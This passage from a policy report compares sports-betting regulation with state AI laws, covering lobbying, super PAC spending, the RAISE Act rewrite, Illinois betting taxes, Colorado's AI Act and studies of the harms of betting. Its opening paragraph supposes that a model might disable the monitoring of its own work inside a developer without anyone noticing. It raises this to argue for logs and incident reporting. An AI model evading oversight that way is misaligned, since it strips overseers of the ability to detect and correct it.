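None of these parties can see much of what happens inside a developer. If a model disabled the monitoring of its own work during an internal project, the evidence would be in the company's logs, and no other company would have a matching record. Even someone working with the model might not notice, just as Naylor noticed nothing from behind the plate. Employees may be the best substitute for a rival operator. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires the state to accept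 incident reports from the public. Outside auditors could also help if they had access to the logs and not just the company's summary of them.

Incentives make this gap worse. Most of the charges in the Clase case concerned fraud against sportsbooks, as Defector notes, so FanDuel was reporting people who were taking its money. An AI developer that reports a loss of control is reporting its own failure, which may lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation. The developer is also the first to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. To check that decision later, a state would need developers to keep the relevant logs, including those for events they decided not to report.

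## Lobbying: California's Proposition 27 and the AI super PACs

After 2018, betting companies spent heavily to persuade state legislators and voters to legalize their business. They did well with legislators, but California voters rejected Proposition 27 in 2022 by one of the widest margins in 30 years. AI companies and their investors have since built up their own political funds. Most of their spending has gone to congressional elections, but the clearest change in AI policy came from a negotiation over one New York bill.

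### How operators won Kansas

In a 2022 investigation, reprinted by The Irish Times (2022), The New York Times reported that betting companies gave state lawmakers money, gifts and visits from sports celebrities, and sometimes used deceptive arguments, to win low taxes and other concessions. The companies gained important allies in the sports leagues, which had fought New Jersey in court for years but came to see betting as a way to keep distracted audiences watching. The leagues soon asked states for a share of the money through the integrity fee.

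Kansas was one of the main examples in the New York Times investigation. Legislators there cut the planned tax rate from 20 percent to 10 percent, exempted some bets from the tax and passed the bill after midnight in the last hours of the session, according to The Lawrence Times' *New York Times investigation shows how sports gambling industry exploited Kansas legislators* (2022). The Beacon (2022) reviewed lobbyist registrations, hearing testimony and campaign finance records and found that casinos, gaming companies and sports teams had helped shape the law from the start while giving hundreds of thousands of dollars to the campaigns of Kansas lawmakers and regulators.

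On April 26, 2022, as the session neared its end, 21 of the lobbyists sponsored a party called "Cigars, Cars and Bars" a few blocks from the statehouse. The Community Voice (2022) reports that the flyer invited all 165 legislators to enjoy prime rib, seafood, cigars and single malt scotch among classic cars.

Lobbyists had told legislators across the country to expect billions of dollars in tax revenue. Kansas at first collected only $271,000 on $350 million in bets, KCUR (2022) reported, or about 8 cents for every $100 wagered. In the month the Kansas City Chiefs won the 2023 Super Bowl, the state received less than $1,200 from more than $194 million in bets, according to The Lawrence Times' *Sports betting apps give away free bets worth millions of dollars* (2023). At a 10 percent tax rate, operators had less than $12,000 in taxable revenue that month. Local fans had probably won a lot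 of money on the Chiefs, but the law also let operators deduct the free bets they gave to customers.

Kansas's receipts later improved, reaching $17.5 million in the 2025 fiscal year. That was about 66 cents per $100 wagered, and a 20 percent tax rate would have raised twice as much from the same betting. Nationally, betting taxes did raise the promised billions, reaching $3.71 billion in 2025. But New York, with its 51 percent rate, accounts for more than a fifth of that total, and a state that accepted a low rate and generous deductions could not expect similar results.

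The Beacon's records support the claim that companies with money at stake took part at every stage of making the Kansas law, but not one critic's stronger claim, made to The Lawrence Times, that lobbyists essentially wrote it. The records also cannot establish that gifts or donations bought the lower tax rate. A low tax helps legal operators compete with illegal bookmakers, and some legislators may have supported it for that reason. The law's design probably mattered as much as the hospitality, because it gave the betting rights to the state's casinos, the businesses best placed to block the law, and so gave them a reason to support it.

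### Two propositions, both defeated

California's tribes already ran the state's casinos, and they did not want to share the betting market with online companies. In November 2022, Californians voted on two rival measures. Proposition 26 would have allowed in-person sports betting at tribal casinos and four private horse racing tracks. Most of the resulting state revenue would have gone to the general fund, with 15 percent for problem gambling and mental health and another 15 percent for enforcement, according to Axios' *California sports betting vote shatters state spending record* (2022). Proposition 27 would have legalized online betting. Jackson lists its backers as FanDuel, DraftKings, BetMGM, Fanatics, PENN Entertainment, Bally's and WynnBet.

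The operators presented their measure as a way to help the homeless. The head of a San Diego task force on homelessness and the chairman of one tribe signed the official argument in favor. In the rebuttal in the California Secretary of State's voter guide, opponents called Proposition 27 a deceptive scheme by out-of-state corporations and noted that more than 50 California tribes opposed it. Tribal casino owners gave the most money both to pass Proposition 26 and to defeat Proposition 27, according to LAist. Proposition 26 also had wealthy opponents, including California's cardrooms, which offer poker and similar games and feared that a clause on civil lawsuits could put them out of business.

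Denver7, citing the campaign finance group OpenSecrets, reported contributions of $372 million for and against Proposition 27 and $153 million for and against Proposition 26, a total of $525 million. Newser's *California Voters Say No to Sports Betting* gives a corrected Associated Press figure of nearly $460 million raised. The larger total probably counts some committees twice, since several campaigned on both measures. One tribal coalition spent $111 million promoting Proposition 26 and opposing Proposition 27. Even the lower total was more than double the previous record for a ballot measure, set in 2020 by Uber, Lyft and other app companies.

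In the early count, about 70 percent of voters rejected Proposition 26 and 84 percent rejected Proposition 27. With two-thirds of ballots counted, Proposition 27 had 1.1 million votes in favor and 5.6 million against. Jackson ranks it as the second least successful California measure in 30 years. CalMatters (2022) noted that California appeared to be the first state whose voters had blocked sports betting entirely.

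WGCU (2022) reported that neither Proposition 26 nor Proposition 27 ever polled well, and that the campaigns for both largely gave up after Labor Day, two months before the vote. Some pollsters blamed the constant attack ads for confusing voters and increasing opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Propositions 26 and 27, which would have legalized sports gaming, lose big* (2022).

Both sides had plenty of money, so the defeat of Proposition 27 does not prove that money cannot buy an election, although it is often taken as proof. The tribes' money may well have helped to defeat the measure, but they could not pass one of their own. A voter who is unsure about a new law can keep things as they are by voting no, so an opponent with enough money for advertising only has to create doubt. Kansas operators faced no such opponent, and they had to convince a majority of 165 legislators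 rather than millions of voters.

### The AI networks and their donors

Most AI political money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to these committees and related nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). They borrowed the method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties.

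The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its committees include Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones.

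Its main rival, Public First, has a similar structure but wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by June, and that the AI company Anthropic contributed $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections, though such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives founded a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include current and former OpenAI employees.

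Meta concentrated on the states. By June 2026 it had put $65 million into two committees, one of them for California, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Both were still inactive, and Meta had spent only $1.9 million through its other committees in Texas and Illinois. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the Texas committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries, including legislative races. Meta and Google also set up a $10 million fund for California legislative races. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, estimated that more than $20 million in AI money had reached state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google (cited in Jenkins). Most of the ads did not mention AI.

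### Alex Bores and the midterms

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to federal filings compiled in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, the groups favoring stronger regulation spent $15.0 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future's Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him. Counts that include smaller committees put spending in his support at about $19 million.

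Bores finished second in the June 2026 Democratic primary to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and won with 39 percent. Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but Lasher promised much the same AI policy. The group's ads may not have decided the race, since Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

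Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist whom Rogelberg interviewed, argued that such campaigns are partly aimed at other politicians. A legislator who watches a colleague face $8 million in attack ads may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. If so, the spending could deter legislators even when it fails to win the election, and counting victories would miss its main effect. Bores drew the opposite lesson, that the race had turned a minor issue into a prominent one.

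The networks won most of the other primaries they entered, but most of their candidates were likely to win anyway. By one count, posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their primaries. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much a super PAC's choice of races can inflate its record. Fairshake, the crypto network, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

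AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, as cited by Stan. They became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the race.

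*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto accounts for most of the money in that count, including $64 million in Ohio, so the count is weak evidence about AI spending. Public First's side had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, who lost, and $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican through a primary, but he lost in November.

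Democrats did well across the country, so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence that voters were rejecting AI money. The votes on data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers and use a lot of electricity, are better evidence of voters' views. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping several Democrats win. But Rogelberg cites a survey from earlier in the year in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. Both findings can be true, since a person who seldom thinks about AI policy may still object to a data center nearby.

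Leading the Future finished the election cycle with just over $20 million on hand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How the RAISE Act changed

In New York, the AI industry got much of what it wanted before any votes were cast in 2026. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but New York governors can bargain over a bill before they sign it. In return for a signature, legislators pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul has negotiated chapter amendments to about one bill in seven, according to MultiState.

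That December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky first reported the details in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, after the sponsors accepted a compromise, and in March 2026 she signed the amendment that replaced it.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
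|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| When a report is due | On evidence of increased risk | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |
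| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest change to the act was the loss of its ban on releasing a model that the developer found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." That term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. As Lapowsky explains, the California text does not stop developers from releasing a model that fails its safety tests. The new threshold also exempts companies that spent heavily to train a powerful model but do not yet earn much.

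State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, had deliberately required developers to report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt. But he told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office insisted on California's narrower rule. The sponsors did keep the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations.

Opponents of the bill had pressed the governor for months. The American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025, partly on text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC, both of which wanted the bill weakened, held fundraisers for Hochul. Leading the Future released its first attack ad against Bores the same week Hochul sent the rewrite to legislators, more than six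 months before his primary. A person who had seen the rewrite told Lapowsky that the super PAC had scared the governor.

The timing suggests that donations may have influenced Hochul's decision, but other evidence makes this less clear. Bores also co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul, which raised about $250,000. Lapowsky's sources said that the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked and dropped parts of the original that the group preferred. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected the decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which the governor objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." Hochul could also easily defend matching California's law as a way to simplify compliance.

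Lobbying still shaped the result, even if the governor acted for those reasons. Gounardes said venture capitalists put a lot of pressure on the negotiations. By copying California's text, New York also adopted concessions that companies had won through a lobbying campaign there, where late amendments had cut fines, removed outside audits and weakened the reporting rules.

### What AI companies want from the states

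Unlike the operators, many AI companies would prefer that states did nothing, but their behavior fits that description only in part.

Leading the Future comes closest. Its spokesman told Jenkins that a national framework should govern AI because state-by-state rules cannot both protect people and encourage innovation. Yet the network also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida and spent $800,000 supporting Kansas Senate President Ty Masterson in his successful primary for governor. Public First ran ads for Donalds too, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption, so at least one of the networks has probably misjudged his position.

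Meta complains about a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in a statement quoted by Quartz, but it has set up committees to support friendly state lawmakers. It has practical reasons to support them, because even if Congress blocked state laws on AI models, state and local officials would still decide much about where Meta can build data centers and how much water those centers can use. Meta needs permission on those matters, much as a sportsbook does.

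Other companies have supported state laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill, although its president helps to fund a campaign against state regulation. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse California's SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying on the law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Companies that already publish safety frameworks give up little by supporting a law that requires them, and the law makes their competitors publish them too. Betting companies that already hold a licence have a similar interest in strict licensing.

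A company can support a state law and still accept federal preemption of state laws. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards," so it could accept preemption as part of a stronger bill. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The two networks therefore disagree mostly about what Congress should require in exchange for preemption, and less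 about whether it should ever override the states.

The companies that want preemption are therefore in much the same position as the operators in California. They need a new law, while their opponents, some of whom have money from the same industry, only have to block it. Rogelberg writes that a slow-moving Congress favors Leading the Future. Delay does spare AI companies new federal duties, but it also leaves every state law in force and gives state legislatures another session to pass more.

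## Changing the rules after enactment: Illinois betting taxes and the Colorado AI Act

Legislatures often change laws after passing them. Illinois raised its betting taxes twice after operators had established themselves in the state, while Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law before the original applied to any company.

### From 15 percent of revenue to a charge on every bet

Until June 2024, Illinois taxed operators' sports betting revenue at 15 percent. Governor JB Pritzker proposed a flat 35 percent rate that year to raise another $200 million, but legislators chose graduated rates late in the budget negotiations, according to InGame. The state takes 20 percent of the first $30 million of annual online revenue, and the rate rises in steps to 40 percent on revenue above $200 million, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5143* (2026), a bill to amend the tax.

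Each rate applies only to the revenue within its band. FanDuel had $509.6 million in online revenue in the fiscal year ending June 2025 and owed $184.8 million in tax, or about 36 percent. At the old rate it would have owed $76.4 million. BetMGM, with $59.1 million in revenue, owed about 23 percent. FanDuel and DraftKings together paid 84 percent of the increase in online betting tax. The smaller operators paid much less than they would have under Pritzker's flat rate, which gave them less reason to fight the change. The state still collected nearly $62 million more than Pritzker had asked for.

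In May 2025 the Illinois legislature added a tax on each online bet. An operator pays 25 cents for each of the first 20 million bets it takes in a fiscal year and 50 cents for every bet after that. Adam Hoffer, a tax specialist at the Tax Foundation, told Front Office Sports that he had never seen a fixed charge per sports bet.

A fixed charge takes most of what an operator earns on a small bet. At a hold of 9.5 percent, a $10 bet earns the operator 95 cents on average. The charge takes 50 cents and the 40 percent tax on revenue takes another 38, leaving 7 cents for staff, advertising and all other costs. On a $100 bet, they leave $5.20. At this hold, an operator paying the top rates loses money on any bet below about $8.80.

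Parlays earn operators more per dollar than other bets, but many customers bet only a few dollars on them in the hope of a large payout. Illinois operators kept 17.7 percent of the money bet on parlays in February 2026, according to *Illinois Wagering Volume Continues To Be Notably Down* (Altruda, 2026). At that rate, a $2 parlay earns the operator about 35 cents, which does not cover even the 50-cent charge.

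### Fewer and larger bets

InGame reported that all ten online operators in Illinois took or planned steps to offset the charge. Circa set a minimum bet of $10. *Illinois Per-Wager Sports Betting Tax Tops $10 Million In September* (Altruda, 2025) describes how the two largest companies passed the cost to customers from September 1. FanDuel added 50 cents to every bet. DraftKings also added a surcharge but waived it for its more loyal customers, for parlays of $10 or more and for single bets of $50 or more.

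The number of online bets that September was 15.2 percent lower than a year earlier. By December the drop in all bets had reached 25.1 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *Gamblers placing fewer wagers in Illinois since new tax imposed*. But the total amount bet rose 9 percent in September and reached a record $1.6 billion in October, according to Altruda's *Illinois Posts Record $1.6 Billion Handle For October* (2025). It fell only 3.4 percent in December, when the average bet was over $50, compared with less than $39 a year before.

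The two surcharges had different effects on parlays. By February 2026 FanDuel's customers were placing 31.3 percent fewer parlays than a year earlier and betting 20.3 percent less money on them. DraftKings' customers were placing 39.7 percent fewer parlays but betting 5 percent more money on them, so the average parlay rose from $18.94 to $32.99. DraftKings waived its surcharge on bets of at least $10, which gave customers a reason to combine several small bets into one larger bet. Combining bets also reduced the company's tax bill. FanDuel announced in April that it would suspend its surcharge until June 19.

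The Sports Betting Alliance, an industry lobbying group, says the tax is driving customers to illegal sites. The state's figures cannot show where the missing bets went. But if they were missing mostly because customers had left, the total amount bet should also have fallen sharply, and in several months it rose. Many bettors seem to have stayed and placed larger bets. The alliance cites this as a danger that experts on problem gambling had warned legislators about.

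The tax has succeeded in raising revenue. It brought in $83.6 million in its first eight months, compared with an estimate of $40 million made before Pritzker signed it. Dougherty (2026), in *Illinois tax revenue from gambling increased 19% last year*, reports that bettors placed 319 million sports bets in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, at least 17 percent fewer than the year before. State tax revenue from sports betting still rose from $428.9 million to $593 million.

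### Why the operators stayed

When Illinois first legalized betting, it had to offer terms that would attract companies. By 2024 those companies had paid for licences and spent heavily to win customers, and they could not recover that money by leaving. Economists who study foreign investment in mines and oil fields call this an obsolescing bargain, in which a government's position improves once the investor has built something it cannot move. Even after paying tax at the higher rates, FanDuel kept about $325 million of its 2025 revenue before its other costs.

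Hard Rock Bet entered Illinois in August 2024 and bet365 in March 2025, both after the graduated rates took effect. Sunk costs do not explain these arrivals. The market was evidently still worth entering, and a newcomer pays only 20 percent on its first $30 million. Operators have also found ways to reduce their tax. The brackets apply to the casino or racetrack whose licence an online company uses, so Fanatics dropped from the 30 percent rate to 20 percent when it changed partners in January 2026, which saved it almost $1 million by the end of February.

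Illinois had meanwhile come to depend on the money. At first, what was left after running the betting system went to a fund for construction projects. Since September 2024, 58 percent of that surplus has gone to the general fund, which pays for ordinary state services. All of the per-bet tax goes there too, so a legislator who wants to repeal that tax must find other money for those services. HB5143, a bill from the chairman of the House Gaming Committee, would have ended the per-bet tax in July 2026, but it stalled. In *Gov. Pritzker’s Wager on a Sports-Betting Tax in Illinois is Paying Off*, Dey (2026) predicted that repeal would not pass while the state was short of money.

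The legislature instead passed more gambling taxes in spring 2026, including one on prediction markets, and Pritzker signed them in June. *Bill filed to repeal betting tax* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that a Republican representative has since proposed repealing the package's tax on sports betting and fantasy contests.

Illinois is an extreme case, but other states have also raised taxes on established operators. New Jersey did so in 2025, seven years after its first legal bets, and Maryland raised its rate on online betting the same year. Maryland Lottery and Gaming's *Sports Wagering Contributes $7.6 Million to the State During June ’26* (2026) shows that the state's receipts from sports betting then rose 48.8 percent in a year, to $132.3 million.

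### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, covered developers, who build or sell systems that help make important decisions about people, and deployers, who use those systems. Both would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers would have had to tell deployers how their systems worked and where they might fail. Deployers would have had to assess the likely effects of their systems and, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, run risk-management programs.

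Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with reservations in 2024, and legislators soon began trying to revise it. Larger revisions failed in two regular sessions and a special session, but the legislature postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026). In March 2026, a working group that Polis had set up proposed a much narrower law based on transparency and notice.

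Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in April. The company claimed that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views, the National Law Review reports. About two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because companies would in effect have to take race, sex and religion into account to prevent unequal outcomes.

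No court has ruled on either claim. The speech argument seems stronger for a chatbot that answers political questions than for software that ranks job applicants, because employers must already follow discrimination law when hiring. The equal-protection argument could apply far beyond AI. Federal employment law has long covered some practices that disadvantage one group without any intent to discriminate, and employers who try to avoid such effects face the same difficulty.

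The parties soon agreed to pause the case. In a joint motion that StateScoop quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act, "or any legislation replacing or amending" it, until the state finished writing rules. A magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27.

### Thirteen days in May

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on May 14.

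Under the 2024 act, a large landlord that screens tenants with software would have had to check the system for possible discrimination and manage the risk, whether or not any applicant complained. Under the new law, the landlord must instead tell applicants that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a decision to reject someone, the landlord must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the landlord must provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

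The developer must describe the software's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of its training data. Both companies must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit.

SB 26-189 is, on balance, weaker than the law it replaced. It drops the duty to check in advance whether a system disadvantages certain groups, and an applicant who never learns that a system disadvantages people like her is unlikely to complain. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law moves the focus from the technology to its effects on people. This reading has some merit, because discrimination remains illegal under older laws and SB 26-189 sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer.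 It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination through such a system (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The narrower law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement could begin weeks or months later because Weiser's promise also covered replacement legislation. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies cannot be penalized for anything they do up to 14 days after the court decides that request.

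Weiser's office published revised draft rules in October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organizations asked for stronger rules.

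### Why the two states moved in opposite directions

Tax revenue accounts for much of the difference. Illinois gained hundreds of millions of dollars by raising its betting taxes. Colorado would have had to spend money enforcing its AI Act and could expect little back except penalties, so no state program depended on keeping the act unchanged. Revenue also helps explain why states have not tightened every betting rule. Tennessee repealed its official data mandate four years after passing it, and the money from that mandate had gone to the leagues and their distributors rather than the state.

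The risk that companies would leave seems less important. Ten operators stayed in or entered Illinois under the new rates. An AI developer could withdraw a hiring tool from Colorado more easily than FanDuel could abandon Illinois, because it would have no licence or local customer base to give up. But the 2024 act also applied to employers, hospitals, lenders and schools, most of which could not leave. They could complain to their own legislators, and many had reason to. The new law contains special provisions for health-care organizations, insurers, lenders and schools.

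Federal pressure came too late to have started the retreat. Legislators were trying to revise the act well before President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and the working group published its proposal before xAI sued. The lawsuit may still have hurried them, since they replaced the act within three weeks of the Justice Department's intervention after failing to agree for two years. They also faced two deadlines, because the session ended in mid-May and the old act was due to take effect on June 30. Federal criticism continued after the repeal. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal singled out the Colorado law that the state had already repealed.

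The duties were also hard to apply. An operator can calculate a 50-cent charge exactly, but a company required to take reasonable care against discrimination has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and how much testing is enough. SB 26-189 removes many of those judgments but still leaves room for dispute. The Chamber of Commerce, for example, objects to the draft rules' test for when software has "materially influenced" a decision.

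The Colorado act's breadth probably did more to weaken it than any single duty. It would have covered a large part of the state's economy, while Illinois's frontier law applies to a handful of very large companies and the Illinois betting taxes fall mainly on two. Difficulty alone would not have defeated the act. Illinois's frontier law requires outside audits, and judging whether a developer has controlled a catastrophic risk is at least as hard as testing a hiring tool.

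The contrast between betting and AI also depends on when each state made its changes. Betting companies got their best terms before they opened for business. In Kansas, for example, legislators halved the planned tax rate in the final version of their bill. Colorado rewrote its AI Act at a similar stage, before any company had built its operations around the law. Illinois changed its betting taxes after launch, when companies had committed to the market and revenue was coming in. Some of the apparent difference between the two industries may therefore be due to the age of their laws.

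### AI laws that became stricter

States are still adding duties for AI companies, even where they have reduced others. Colorado weakened its AI Act but passed a separate chatbot safety law in the same session. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut that give advance notice of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The Illinois audit requirement goes beyond the frontier laws of California and New York.

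A state can also keep its law in place when a company sues, as Minnesota has so far. It banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, claiming that it violated the First Amendment. The court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The ban covers one practice that few businesses would defend in public, so it did not provoke the broad opposition that Colorado faced.

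All of these are new laws. A state that added duties to an AI law companies already follow would be a closer parallel to Illinois's tax increases. California's SB 53, already in force, is the most obvious candidate. The legislature could require developers to report stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt, or restore the outside audits it removed before passage. Developers have already built compliance programs around the law and would find it costly to give up Californian customers. But the state would gain no revenue, which was the main reason Illinois kept raising its taxes.

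## What studies of legalization found about harm

Most states wrote their betting laws before anyone had measured what legal betting did to people's finances or health. Good evidence began to appear in 2024, and it suggests a small average effect on debt that is clearer for online than for in-person betting. Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect, and some of the largest published figures rest on weak comparisons.

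### Comparing states before and after

Suppose that in 2020, 10 percent of borrowers in one state and 12 percent in another are seriously behind on a debt. The first state legalizes online betting in 2021 and the second does not. By 2023 the rates are 13 and 14 percent. The first state's rate rose by three points, but the second state's rose by two without legal betting, so a researcher would attribute only one point to legalization.

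This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. It assumes that without legalization the first state's rate would also have risen by two points. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two states' rates followed similar trends before the law changed.

States legalized sports betting on different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, define it as a setting in which each state adopts a policy on some date and keeps it afterward. With 30 staggered launches, a local event such as a factory closing is less likely to explain the whole result.

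Staggered adoption can also lead researchers to miss real harm. Suppose the second state legalizes in 2024, and by 2025 betting has raised its rate of harm by one point. If the harm in the first state is still growing, betting may raise the rate there by another point over the same period. A researcher who uses the first state as the comparison would subtract one increase from the other and find no effect. *Two-stage differences in differences* (Gardner, 2022) explains why the standard regression can mislead when effects vary between states or over time. Newer methods avoid the problem, for instance by comparing each state only with states that have not yet legalized.

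### Debt, savings and food

Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, used credit records for 4.4 million adults from March 2016 to June 2023. In states that launched online betting, the average credit score fell by 0.39 percent, or about 2.8 points on a scale that ends at 850. Debt sent to collection agencies rose by about 8 percent, or $30 per person. Bankruptcies hardly changed for two years but were 25 to 30 percent above their earlier level by the third and fourth years, a rise from about seven filings per 10,000 people each quarter to about nine.

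The margins of error in that draft are probably too small. Hollenbeck and colleagues calculated them by county, although legislatures legalize betting for whole states. Counties in the same state share a law and much of an economy, so they are not independent evidence.

The version accepted by *Management Science* estimates that online betting lowered the average credit score by about 12 points, compared with 0.7 points for legal betting of any kind. The 12 points are the extra effect of adding online betting where people could already bet in person. That comparison is fragile because few states kept betting in person only, and those that did, such as Mississippi and Montana, differ greatly from New York or Illinois. Many other states launched online betting within months of opening their first betting counters. Credit card delinquencies fell slightly in the 2024 draft but rose in the published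 paper.

*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is a better guide to the average effect. It combines a 5 percent sample of US credit reports with spending records from more than 80 million accounts. Legalization raised deposits at online sportsbooks about tenfold. The share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points from 10.71 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points. The effect grew to half a point after three years. The estimated drop in the median credit score, about one point, was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

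Goss and Mangrum found no increase in bankruptcies, but this and the earlier result can both be true because the two teams measured different things. Hollenbeck and colleagues estimated the likelihood of filing, while Goss and Mangrum measured the share of people with a bankruptcy on their credit report, including those who had filed years earlier. Two extra filings per 10,000 people each quarter would raise that share by only 0.08 percentage points in a year, too little for their study to detect.

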